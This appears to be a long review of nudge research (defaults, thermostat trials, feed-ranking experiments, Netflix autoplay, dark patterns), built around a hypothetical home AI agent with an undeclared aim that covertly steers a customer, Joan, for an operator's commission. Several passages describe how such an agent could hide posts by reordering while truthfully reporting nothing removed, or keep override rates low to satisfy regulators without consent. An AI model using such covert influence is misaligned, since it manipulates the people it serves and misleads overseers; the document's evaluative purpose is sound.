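Pooling more studies has not settled how much changes in choice architecture affect behavior. In 2025, Hu and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 14 other meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants, according to the summary in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a paper on self-regulation. The average effect was 0.27. It was 0.29 when the researchers averaged across models of publication bias, but fell to 0.004 when they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

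Hu and colleagues caution that such corrections can go too far. The underlying reviews were generally of low quality, and only three had plans registered in advance. Structural nudges again had the largest average effect, at 0.40 compared with 0.23 for information, though that difference could be due to chance.

Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined a still wider pool of 269 meta-analyses. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, which is small, but there was strong evidence that it was above zero. However, the pool mixes nudges with incentives and with "boosts", which aim to improve people's own decision-making skills.

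The most discouraging result concerns climate-related behaviour, such as saving energy and recycling. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 effects from 91 field studies. The average benefit was 0.093 before correction for publication bias and zero after correction with robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA). The data were more than 60 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not. The true effects varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

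That verdict depends heavily on the correction. When Hardaker and colleagues dropped the models that extrapolate from a study's precision, the benefit was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive. Only 11 of the 144 effects were in the category they call nudges. Most of the others came from giving people information, comparing them with others or trying to engage them. The 11 nudges had a corrected benefit of 0.17, with a plausible range from zero to 0.45. This paper and Maier and colleagues' letter are not independent confirmations, because both use RoBMA and share an author, the statistician František Bartoš.

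Researchers who have a record of every trial, including the failures, do not need to correct for publication bias. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* recommends relying on experiments that this bias cannot affect, alongside statistical corrections. Government nudge units, which test changes to public services, have supplied some of these experiments.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the results of all 165 trials that two American nudge units had run from 2015 to mid-2019, with about 37 million participants. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The smaller figure is the better forecast for a typical government nudge.

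The gap has causes besides publication bias. Only 7% of the studies in DellaVigna and Linos's analysis would have met the entry criteria of Mertens and colleagues, who excluded trials that combined several techniques. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), the Data Colada researchers object that the academic average also mixes results that can't sensibly be combined. A bigger limitation for judging a home agent is that DellaVigna and Linos left out changes to defaults, which are among the easiest nudges for an agent to make.

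### Defaults and why they work

Defaults have the best evidence of a large effect. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons with 73,675 participants. In each, some people had to opt in and others had to opt out. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. Where the choice was yes or no, preselecting an option made people about 27 percentage points more likely to end up with it. The effect was positive in 46 comparisons, unclear in ten and negative in two. It was larger for consumer purchases and seemed smaller for environmental choices.

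Psychologists have proposed three reasons why people stay with a default. The most obvious is that keeping the preset option takes no effort. Chile greatly increased the effort of opting out of organ donation when it replaced a tick-box with a notarised statement. People may also take a default as advice about what is best for them, and in one study they followed defaults less when they distrusted the designer. Finally, a default can become the reference point. People then treat the preset option as something they already have, and giving it up feels like a loss.

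To find out which of these mechanisms matter most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders judge how strongly each default was likely to trigger each one. Defaults judged likely to imply advice had larger effects. So did those judged likely to set a reference point, though that result was less certain. Effort made no clear difference, but the coders worked from descriptions of the experiments, few of which had made opting out difficult. Effort does seem to matter elsewhere. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a meta-analysis on healthy eating in which making healthy food easier to reach worked better than nutrition labels or attractive pictures.

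All three mechanisms could affect Joan, the invented customer whose sleep agent wants her to order dinner. Moving the 5:45 meeting would take effort. She might assume the agent picked the time for her benefit, since she hired it to help her. After a few weeks, a late Wednesday meeting might feel normal. Researchers have studied thermostat defaults, a closer test case, in real buildings, but no one has measured whether people trust a default more when their own agent sets it.

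The figure of 0.68 may be too high, because Jachimowicz and colleagues did not use the kind of selection models that later shrank the general average. To check for publication bias, they instead looked for gaps in the pattern of published results. They found signs that some studies with *larger* effects were missing, and filling the gaps raised the average to 0.80. They warned that a related test is unreliable when effects vary as much as these do. Simmons and colleagues suggest that large effects may be missing because researchers don't bother to test defaults when they already know the answer. Large default effects are probably real, though their exact size is uncertain.

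### Why effects fail to carry over

A nudge that works in one place often does little in another. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) lists pairs of studies with conflicting results for reminders, appeals to identity and messages that give people a sense of ownership. It examines two likely causes, baseline motivation and substitution.

Baseline motivation is how much people want to do something before anyone nudges them. A reminder has little effect on people who were going to act anyway or who don't intend to act. Substitution occurs when a nudge moves people from one way of doing something to another without changing the total. If Joan's agent gets her to order noodles through its partner on a night when she would have phoned the pizzeria, the operator earns a commission but Joan cooks no less. A tester who counted only the partner's orders would overestimate the agent's effect on her diet.

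*Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research that found that nudges worked better when people already wanted the option they were nudged towards, and that telling people about the nudge made no difference to how well it worked. A dim kitchen might lead someone who likes noodles to order them, but have no effect on someone who finds takeaway food too salty.

The effect may also depend on the kind of behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' data, nudges had an average effect of 0.45 on environmental choices and 0.33 on food, but only 0.17 on health, where the true effect could be zero. *Emotion Beyond Bias* suggests that nudges work better on choices people make once, such as picking a dish, than on behaviour they must repeat, such as exercising. None of the differences between areas was statistically reliable, so this is a guess. If it is right, an agent would have an advantage over a poster or a form, because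 it could set up the choice again every evening.

An agent also has less need for its nudges to generalize, because it can test a nudge in the same kitchen where it will later use it. A government that copies a nudge from a journal has to hope that it will work on different people in a different place.

### The best of 20 nudges

The following calculation estimates how much an agent could gain by testing. It is the author's own, not taken from any of the studies.

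Suppose an agent has 20 nudges, with true effects drawn at random from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the spread that Schimmack obtained from RoBMA. About half push people the wrong way. The largest of 20 draws is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best nudge has an expected effect of 1.87 × 0.3, or about 0.56.

The agent would get that result if it knew every true effect, but it has to measure them, and each measurement contains some error. Suppose the *standard error*, the typical size of that error, is also 0.3, about what a trial with 22 people in each group would give. The measured effects then vary both because the nudges differ and because of the errors, with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42. The highest measurement will average 1.87 × 0.42, or about 0.79. True differences between the nudges make up half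 of the variance in the measurements, so the nudge that looks best has an expected true effect of only half of 0.79, about 0.40, or 16 minutes of earlier bedtime.

Someone who picks one of these nudges blindly can expect an average effect of zero, but an agent can try all 20 and select the one that appears to work best. An operator that quoted the agent's own log for its best nudge would typically report an effect of 0.79, about twice the real one, so a tester should measure the winning nudge again on new data.

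The answer depends most on how much the true effects differ:

| Standard deviation of true effects | Best of 20, if the agent knew the true effects | The one that looks best, with a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, as in the climate studies | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.3, from RoBMA | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.5, from the other correction that Schimmack examined | 0.93 | 0.80 |

If nudges in the home differ as little as the climate interventions did, testing them is not worth the time. Even the 0.3 may be too high for one household, because it comes from studies of different people, behaviours and measures, and Szaszi and colleagues suspect that some of the variation reflects publication bias. An agent may, however, be able to use stronger combinations of nudges than any these studies tested.

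If the other assumptions are wrong, the figures in the table could be too high or too low. If the average effect is above zero, as it probably is for defaults, each figure should be higher by that average. The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. If Schimmack's alternative is right and a few nudges produce most of the effect, one set of 20 might contain a very strong nudge and another might contain none.

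The calculation treats the 20 nudges as unrelated, which is unlikely in a real home. Moving Joan's grocery order, giving her a late meeting and dimming her kitchen all make it harder for her to cook. If the 20 nudges amount to only five distinct ones, the expected effects fall from 0.56 to 0.35 and from 0.40 to 0.25. But an agent can also reverse some nudges. If dimming the kitchen makes Joan cook more, the agent can brighten it instead. An agent that could reverse all 20 nudges and knew their true effects would have an expected best effect of about 0.65.

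An agent that works in one home may not achieve a standard error as low as 0.3. Doing so would take roughly 22 evenings with each change and 22 without it. Testing 20 changes one at a time would take 880 evenings, or nearly two and a half years. With a standard error of 0.6, the expected true effect of the change that appears to work best falls to about 0.25. An agent could learn much faster if it varied several settings at once or pooled data from thousands of customers.

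Finally, the calculation assumes that the chosen nudge keeps working. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the effects of letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' fade by 10 to 20% a year after the letters stop. Nobody knows how quickly people get used to a dim kitchen. If Joan got used to hers, the agent could switch to its second-best nudge, which has an expected effect of 0.42 if the agent knows the true effects.

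## Temperature, light and other settings in a room

The best field evidence on influence through home settings comes from thermostats. They suit experiments because they can record both the programmed temperature and the changes people then make by hand. No AI agent took part in the studies described here. Building staff, householders or fairly simple software programmed the thermostats.

Joan's sleep agent raises the question of whether a room's temperature can get people to do something else, such as go to bed earlier or order dinner. The thermostat studies show only whether people leave a temperature alone.

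### Offices and student rooms

For *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* (2013), Brown, Johnstone and colleagues changed the default thermostat settings in an OECD office building and recorded what employees chose over six weeks of a heating season. Lowering the default by 1°C reduced the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average. The researchers attributed 65% of that reduction, about 0.25°C, to the employees' behaviour. The rest probably came from a cap on how high the thermostats could go.

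Lowering the default by 1°C reduced the chosen settings more than lowering it by 2°C did. One explanation the researchers proposed is that people feel no difference within a certain range of temperatures and adjust the thermostat only when the temperature is outside that range. The default had less effect on employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment.

A larger experiment at the University of Delaware varied both the default setting and how often staff restored it. Nelson-Poteet (2025), in *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, studied 566 rooms in five student residences over four weeks in autumn 2024. The heating normally came on below 22.2°C and the cooling above 23.9°C. Students could raise or lower both limits by up to 1.7°C (3°F).

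Staff first returned every thermostat to the standard setting. They then left about a fifth of the rooms as a control group. They lowered the default straight to the coolest setting in half of the other rooms, and in weekly steps in the rest. They restored the default at about six in the morning, either every weekday or only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Students could change the setting back at any time, but nobody told them about the resets until the study was over.

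The rooms with weekly steps give the clearest picture. The table shows average settings in °C relative to the standard one:

| Week | Default in the stepped rooms | Stepped rooms, reset twice a week | Stepped rooms, reset every weekday | Control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 |

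Without resets, students turned their thermostats down by almost 1°C. In the first week, the resets therefore kept the stepped rooms warmer than students would have made them, but by the fourth week they kept the rooms cooler. Students can't have preferred both, so the default itself must have accounted for much of the temperature difference.

By the fourth week, all four reset schedules had lowered the setting by 0.5 to 0.8°C compared with the control rooms, after allowing for differences before the experiment. Two weeks after staff stopped the resets, the gap was still 0.4 to 0.6°C, and more than three-quarters of the rooms stayed at the last default all that week.

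The air temperature in the rooms changed less than the thermostat settings did. In the fourth week, the air was 0.3 to 0.5°C cooler than in the control rooms. Most rooms stopped cooling at about 22°C, although the heating would not have come on until 20.6°C. A tester who looked only at the thermostat settings would overestimate the change in temperature that the students felt.

Lowering the default gradually had no advantage over lowering it all at once. This conflicts with earlier research, including the OECD experiment, but the Delaware change was smaller and may not have needed disguising. Nelson-Poteet estimates that the coolest default was only about 0.6°C below what students preferred, whereas the OECD experiment pushed people by roughly 1.7 to 2.8°C.

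The season mattered more. A trial run in warm weather drew so many complaints about room temperatures that the researchers abandoned it after a week. The participants' quiet acceptance in the main study is therefore little evidence of what would happen in a heatwave.

### Why two home studies seem to disagree

People who adjust a thermostat at home usually pay the energy bill, unlike those in offices and student residences. Two large studies of homes seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether people tolerate temperatures set automatically.

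Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,385 households in California. They offered half the households a free, professionally installed smart thermostat, and the other half kept their existing thermostats. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. Over 18 months, the new thermostats changed electricity use by −0.09% and gas use by +1.70%, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

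The owners had programmed schedules that, on average, set the heating to 17.8°C and the cooling to 26.0°C, which would use less energy than the settings the US Department of Energy recommends. But they overrode these schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually for more warmth in winter and more cooling in summer. The thermostat came with a phone app, so they could change the temperature without getting up.

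Brandon and colleagues conclude that these overrides cancelled the savings. That is plausible but unproven, because the control households may have adjusted their old thermostats just as often. The researchers had no record of how those households used them. Households that programmed energy-saving schedules used 8 to 19% less gas than the control group, but they had chosen to save energy and might have done so with any thermostat.

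In the second study, people seldom intervened. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied homes in Ontario that already had an Ecobee thermostat. In August 2019, Ecobee invited a random group of owners to turn on a feature that slightly cools the house before the hours when electricity costs most, 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., and lets it warm up during them. The analysis covered 2,133 thermostats, 1,319 of them in the invited group.

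The feature raised the target temperature by an average of 0.9°C during the expensive hours. Air conditioners ran about seven minutes less in each of those hours, a cut of 88%. That figure includes the effect of overrides. When people overrode the feature, they appeared to undo its change completely, but they overrode it too rarely to affect the average much.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

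| | Brandon and colleagues | Blonz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the temperature | The household programmed its own schedule | Software adjusted the household's schedule, after the household had turned the feature on |
| Size of the change | Whatever the household chose; some let the house get very cold while they were out | 0.9°C on average, with a control for making it stronger or weaker |
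| Hours affected | All day and night, for heating and cooling | Six hours on summer weekdays, for cooling |
| Money | No detectable saving | C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day |
| Who was at home | Not recorded | Motion sensors showed that many homes were often empty in those hours |

Occupancy probably explains a good deal of this, because many people were at work and had nothing to override. Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the household's usual setting, counting only hours when a sensor detected somebody moving. The feature increased the daytime gap by about 0.3°C in the third of homes that were occupied most often. They detected no increase in the other two-thirds.

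The slow pace of the change may also have helped. A house takes hours to warm up after its air conditioner stops, so discomfort didn't rise noticeably until the afternoon. In data from the previous summer, the gap between actual and preferred temperature climbed quickly in the minutes before an override. People seem to act on what they feel, and they may not feel a change until long after the software has made it.

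The money was modest, about C$20 to C$27 over a summer, but people knew about it and it gave them a reason to accept a slightly warmer house. To activate the feature, they had to agree to its terms, name their electricity supplier and confirm that their prices varied by time of day. Only 367 of the 1,319 invited households completed these steps. Owners who would have hated the feature may never have turned it on.

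The two override rates are also hard to compare directly because the studies counted overrides differently. Brandon and colleagues counted every temporary change in either direction, at any hour. Blonz and colleagues found overrides on about 5% of summer days, but they counted only reductions in the target temperature between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., and excluded days when the thermostat was already on a manual setting at 10 a.m. Their count would miss someone who came home at 6 p.m. and turned on the air conditioning. The 5% also covers all the households in the study, including those without the feature. Even so, 77% of the households overrode their thermostat at least once, so most evidently knew how.

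Neither study resembles Joan's situation very closely. Ecobee's customers knew what the feature was for and could weaken it, whereas Joan's agent has an undeclared aim. The Ontario results suggest that people will tolerate a small change with a declared purpose, but they don't show what those people would have done if the purpose had been secret and they had found out.

### Schedules that stay the same for years

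Ecobee let its customers choose how aggressively the feature worked, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 as the default. Six months later the average was still just below 4. About 72% of households had kept the level they first chose, and those who changed it were almost as likely to make it stronger as weaker. Only 7% turned the feature off after trying it.

In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026), Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed data from 1,263 Ecobee thermostats in California between 2017 and 2025. They put 63.4% of the households in a group they call "Passive Default". These households used only the thermostat's three built-in schedules (Home, Sleep and Away), and their typical indoor temperatures differed by only about 1°C across the three. The group's average settings did not shift over the years, even in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home all day.

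The researchers conclude that these households accepted the factory configuration and never revisited it. The evidence for this is a little weaker than it sounds, because a household can keep the name "Sleep" and still change the temperature Ecobee assigned to it, and a steady group average could hide changes in individual homes. A smaller group, 3.2% of the sample, also kept the three factory names but had clearly changed the temperatures, since they programmed the heating to fall from about 18°C when they were at home to 14°C when they were away.

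Still, it is hard to explain why settings didn't drift over nine years if most people regularly reconsider them. Méndez and colleagues suggest that people may find the interface too much trouble, be satisfied with their settings, or have nothing to prompt them to think about it. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The sample is also limited to people who volunteered their data, and they tend to have larger homes and higher incomes than average.

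An agent has more influence when it changes a standing schedule than when it makes a single adjustment. If it edits the Sleep temperature in the schedule once, the new setting could easily still be in place years later.

People with stable schedules won't necessarily accept every change, however. Méndez and colleagues cite research on programmes in which electricity companies adjust customers' thermostats directly to reduce demand. Overrides eliminated nearly half of the potential reduction, and the size of the imposed change helped to predict when people would override it.

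### Lift doors, music, food and light

Fewer trials have tested other changes to a room, but some of those trials measured what people did next, which is closer to what an agent with an undeclared aim would try to influence. People, not AI agents, designed all of these changes.

The best example involves making something slower to use. In *Reducing Elevator Energy Use* (1981), Van Houten, Nau and Merrigan tried to get people at a university to use the lifts less. They first posted the lifts' daily energy use on the doors, then added signs that encouraged people to take the stairs. Neither made a difference. When they made the doors close more slowly, energy use fell by a third. A second experiment confirmed the result and found that fewer people took the lift. The researchers could start with a long delay, gradually shorten it and still save energy.

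This comparison is unusually useful because it tested words and surroundings in the same place. Someone who reviewed only the messages would have found the signs, which had no effect, and missed the delay. But a university lift has a staircase nearby, so a delay would probably have much less effect in a tower block.

There is less evidence on music. North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1997), in *In-Store Music Affects Product Choice*, alternated French and German music beside a supermarket's wine display for two weeks. Shoppers bought 40 bottles of French wine and 8 of German on days with French music, and 12 French and 22 German on days with German music. Few of the shoppers who answered a questionnaire thought the music had affected them. The sample was only 82 bottles from one shop, so the true effect could be far smaller. The study also concerns a choice between two similar products, which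 is easier to sway than a decision about whether to cook.

How easy a food is to get has a modest effect on how much of it people eat. In *Nudge to Nobesity I*, Rozin and colleagues (2011) rearranged a cafeteria's pay-by-weight salad bar, moving some foods about 25 centimetres further away or replacing a spoon with tongs. People took 8 to 16% less of those foods. A home agent can't move food around, but it can affect which foods are easy to get by deciding what the supermarket delivers.

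Of the settings covered here, light is the easiest for home agents to control, but the evidence for its influence is the weakest. Nelson-Poteet cites an experiment by Heydarian and colleagues in which default lighting led people to choose more energy-efficient settings. The experiment used a virtual office, so nobody had to spend a working day under the lights. It also tested which lights people chose rather than how the light affected their behavior. There seems to be no field experiment on whether a dim kitchen discourages cooking.

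### What overrides reveal about consent

Suppose an agent lowers a family's living-room temperature by 1°C every evening, and its log shows two overrides in a month. The family may not be content, though the operator might cite the low number of overrides as evidence that it is. The Delaware study gives several reasons to doubt that evidence. They come from a survey that Nelson-Poteet sent to the students afterwards, which received 235 complete replies, a response rate of about 20%.

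Some students didn't know they could change the temperature in their rooms. Twenty-four per cent had not known how to adjust the thermostat. In answer to another question, 27% said they thought their thermostat didn't work and 45% were unsure, although inspections of every room found no broken thermostats. One student in the trial run had tried the thermostat once, concluded that it did nothing, and never touched it again.

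Repeated resets might even lead people to believe that the thermostat doesn't work, since it keeps returning to another number. Among students whose rooms had resets, 30% thought the thermostat didn't work, compared with 21% in the control rooms. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, an agent that keeps resetting the temperature could reduce overrides by convincing people that overriding is pointless.

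Other students may have known how to change the temperature and still held back. Most of the students shared a room, and two-thirds said that other people's comfort affected their decision. More than 80% said they would adjust the temperature more often if it were easier. An agent's log would show no complaint from any of these students.

Many also didn't notice the experiment. When the survey told them about it, only half of those in rooms with resets thought that their room had been included. In the control rooms, 35% wrongly thought the same. People who don't know that a setting has changed can't consent to the change by leaving the setting alone.

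Once students knew what the study had done, 57% disagreed that it had tried to manipulate them and 14% agreed. But 31% said they would refuse $25 to have their room in the study for another semester. So even when few people override a setting, a sizeable minority might have refused it if asked.

A high override rate is also ambiguous, because some people plan their overrides. In the Californian homes that Brandon and colleagues studied, many of the largest overrides came from a few households that left at a regular time but came home at unpredictable times. They programmed the heating to a very low temperature every morning and turned it up whenever they got home.

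The count also depends on how often the agent tries again. These figures come from the Delaware control rooms and the rooms that went straight to the coolest setting:

| Resets by staff | Changes by students, per room over four weeks | Rooms at their default at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None after the start | 2.0 | 25% |
| Twice a week | 2.3 | 82% |
| Every weekday | 3.8 | 94% |

Students in the rooms with daily resets made the most changes to their thermostats, but those changes achieved the least. How long each override lasted and who changed the setting next are more informative than the number of overrides, from which alone an evaluator might conclude that these students were firmly in control.

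An agent or its operator could also keep the override rate low by choosing what to change and when. On this evidence, people are most likely to reverse a change that is large, makes them uncomfortably hot, and happens while they are at home. They tend to leave alone small changes, changes that happen while they are out, and schedules they set up long ago. An operator that promised regulators a low override rate could meet its target by sticking to what people tend to leave alone, without asking anyone what they wanted.

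The control rooms are a better benchmark than the override count because they show what students chose when nobody kept resetting the thermostat. About half of the stepped rooms stayed at the standard temperature throughout the first week, compared with 32% of the control rooms. Nobody could have learned from the stepped rooms' logs alone that some occupants would otherwise have turned the heating down.

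## Order and effort in feeds and apps

An agent can influence someone through a feed or an app without writing any of the content. It can reorder items, hide them, set the default for what plays next, and add or remove friction by changing how many steps an option takes. Reordering can also hide items. If someone reads only the first 20 of 200 posts, moving a post from fifth place to 150th has almost the same effect as deleting it, although the agent could truthfully report that it had removed nothing.

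The students in Delaware could at least feel that their rooms were cold, whereas a missing post leaves no gap in a feed.

Researchers have run several large experiments on feeds. In all of them, people decided what the feed should favour, and a platform's software or a research program applied that rule. Sometimes a language model labelled posts, but none of the experiments tested a personal agent.

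### Feed experiments on Facebook, X and Bluesky

During the 2020 US election, researchers moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users from the platforms' usual ranking to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But their political attitudes did not detectably change, and this result became the best-known evidence that ranking has little effect on what people think.

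In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. After three days of normal use, a browser extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for a week. It targeted political posts that a language model had scored as having at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices.

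In one experiment, the extension pushed these hostile posts down the feed. They had made up about a tenth of the posts participants viewed, or roughly 17 a day, and exposure to them fell by 91% compared with the control group. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. Participants could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough, but few can have done so. The second experiment changed the feed's content as well as its order, because the extension inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, about 11 a day on average.

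*Science* published a revised version of the paper in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The more hostile feed lowered people's warmth towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and the calmer feed raised it by about the same amount. People also felt angrier and sadder while reading the more hostile feed, and less so while reading the calmer one, by about four or five points out of 100. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

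Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Because 24% of these users had been on the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could separate the effect of switching the algorithm on from the effect of switching it off. X's algorithm also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the experiment tested selection and order together.

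*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension altered what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two only reordered posts and comments. The other three replaced or added posts, for example by inserting news from reliable outlets.

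| Change to the feed | People and length | Behaviour | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: ranking switched off | Users during the 2020 election | Substantially less time and activity | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched on | 1,206 people, seven weeks | Engagement up by 0.14 standard deviations | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; hostility between parties unchanged |
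| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched off | 3,759 people, seven weeks | No clear change | No clear change |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts pushed down | 727 people, one week | No clear change | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts added | 529 people, one week | No clear change | 2.5 points colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues: five new rankings, pooled | 9,386 people, six months | Per day, 22 seconds less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit and 19 more on X | Gap between feelings for own party and the other 1.5 points narrower |

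All the effects on attitudes are small. Stray and colleagues' main measure of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, equivalent to about one minute in the earlier bedtime example. They had planned to test ten outcomes, so one result below the usual 5% threshold is weaker evidence than it would be if they had tested only one. The result is more credible because all five rankings moved the measure in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found something similar. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls the change small but argues that it matters partly because it compares well with earlier experiments.

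Changes in behaviour were a poor guide to changes in attitudes. In the 2020 study, people used the platforms much less but thought the same as before. Piccardi and colleagues found a change in feelings but no clear change in visits, reposts, likes or time on X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with calmer feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, but the 2024 version of the Piccardi paper found only differences in the expected direction that could have been due to chance. If an operator shows that customers use their feeds as much as before, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent has not changed their views.

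When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. The participants had known all along that their feeds would be altered, according to The Decoder.

Another 2026 experiment assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three custom feeds for eight weeks. One feed ranked posts by likely engagement, one was chronological, and one made the politically extreme accounts that engagement ranking favours less prominent. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the last two showed people less contentious content and still gave them a good experience. However, the supplement to the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), shows that participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share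 or comment at least three times a week. The experiment can't show how much people would have used each feed without these requirements.

### Why so many results are null

Gauthier and colleagues offer a good explanation for why, in the table, switching ranking on changed people's views but switching it off did not. Among people who moved to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The accounts they followed affected what they would have seen in either feed. Even in chronological order, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

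People keep following those accounts after the algorithm is turned off. The Facebook and Instagram users in 2020 already had ranked feeds when the experiment began, so turning off the ranking would not have undone its earlier effect on whom they followed. The asymmetry may also exist because users had to actively choose X's chronological feed, and people who want that much control may respond differently to what they read. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they could not rule out this explanation.

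Someone testing a home agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose Joan's sleep agent spends a month adding food accounts to the list behind her feed, and a tester then turns it off for a week to see whether she orders less. The accounts would still be on the list. If her orders stayed the same, the tester might conclude that the agent had had no effect.

A broad change to a feed may also push people in several directions at once. Chronological order on Facebook brought more political content but less incivility, and these two changes could have had opposite effects on how people felt about their opponents. Piccardi and colleagues make a similar argument for their narrower method. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, promoting constructive posts had no clear effect on hostility. Promoting them and demoting toxic posts reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, but the difference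 between the two rankings was too small to be sure of.

Results also depend on which opinions a study measures. Switching on X's algorithm changed what people thought about the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but not which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. Opinions about recent events are probably easier to shift than a party loyalty held for decades. None of these experiments measured everyday choices such as what to have for dinner, which may be easier still to influence.

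The intervention was also diluted, because Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on computers, and most people read social media on their phones. An agent that controlled someone's feed on every device would not have this problem.

Finally, trials that compare individuals miss any effect on the platform as a whole. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to X's chronological feed and found that the two sides of a debate became less separated across the network, even though Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on individuals' polarisation. That result depends on the simulation's assumptions.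 An agent that rearranges one person's feed gives nobody a reason to post differently, so this explanation hardly applies to Joan, though it matters for platforms.

### Leaving posts out

Deleting posts is a blunter method than ranking them. In *The Elite Effect*, by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, participants read X for 28 days through a research app that could hide posts without leaving a visible gap. One group saw no posts from political leaders. According to the paper's full title, blocking the leaders made people less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from unreliable sources.

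That would be a benefit, and it came from removing things that people had chosen to follow or that X had chosen for them. But about half of the 1,214 people assigned to the study dropped out, far more than the researchers had expected, and those who stayed for the month may not respond like those who left. The participants also knew that the researchers would modify their feeds, while an agent's customer might not know that the agent is modifying theirs.

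### What plays next

The best figures on autoplay are for Netflix, which starts the next episode automatically after a five-second countdown. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) compared people who turned autoplay off with people who left it on, and with their own viewing in the previous six months. The 76 participants were all moderate to heavy users, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*.

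Without autoplay, people watched 21 minutes less a day on average, and each session was 17 minutes shorter. They took about 24 seconds longer between programmes. These longer pauses can't account for much of the lost viewing time, since someone who watches four episodes has only three gaps, which add about 72 seconds in all. People must mostly have stopped sooner. They also didn't return sooner for another session, so they don't seem to have made up the lost time later that evening.

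The sample was small, and these people had just turned off autoplay themselves, so they may have been paying more attention to how much they watched. The figures also cover only Netflix, so some of the lost minutes could have gone to YouTube.

For a home agent, this is still some of the most relevant evidence. Home Assistant already lets Claude change media players' queues, and an agent that could queue the next episode or leave the screen blank would be making the same change. A 17-minute difference at the end of an evening is about the size of effect someone would want from a sleep agent. An operator that earned money from viewing would find it just as useful for keeping people up.

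### How many steps an option takes

Designers can make an option harder to refuse by adding steps, which researchers on dark patterns call *obstruction*. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on such designs. The researchers offered Americans an identity-theft protection plan through screens with no dark patterns, mild ones or aggressive ones. Participants believed their own money was at stake. The researchers never took any, and told everyone the truth at the end, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

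| Screens | Signed up, of those who finished | Signed up, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

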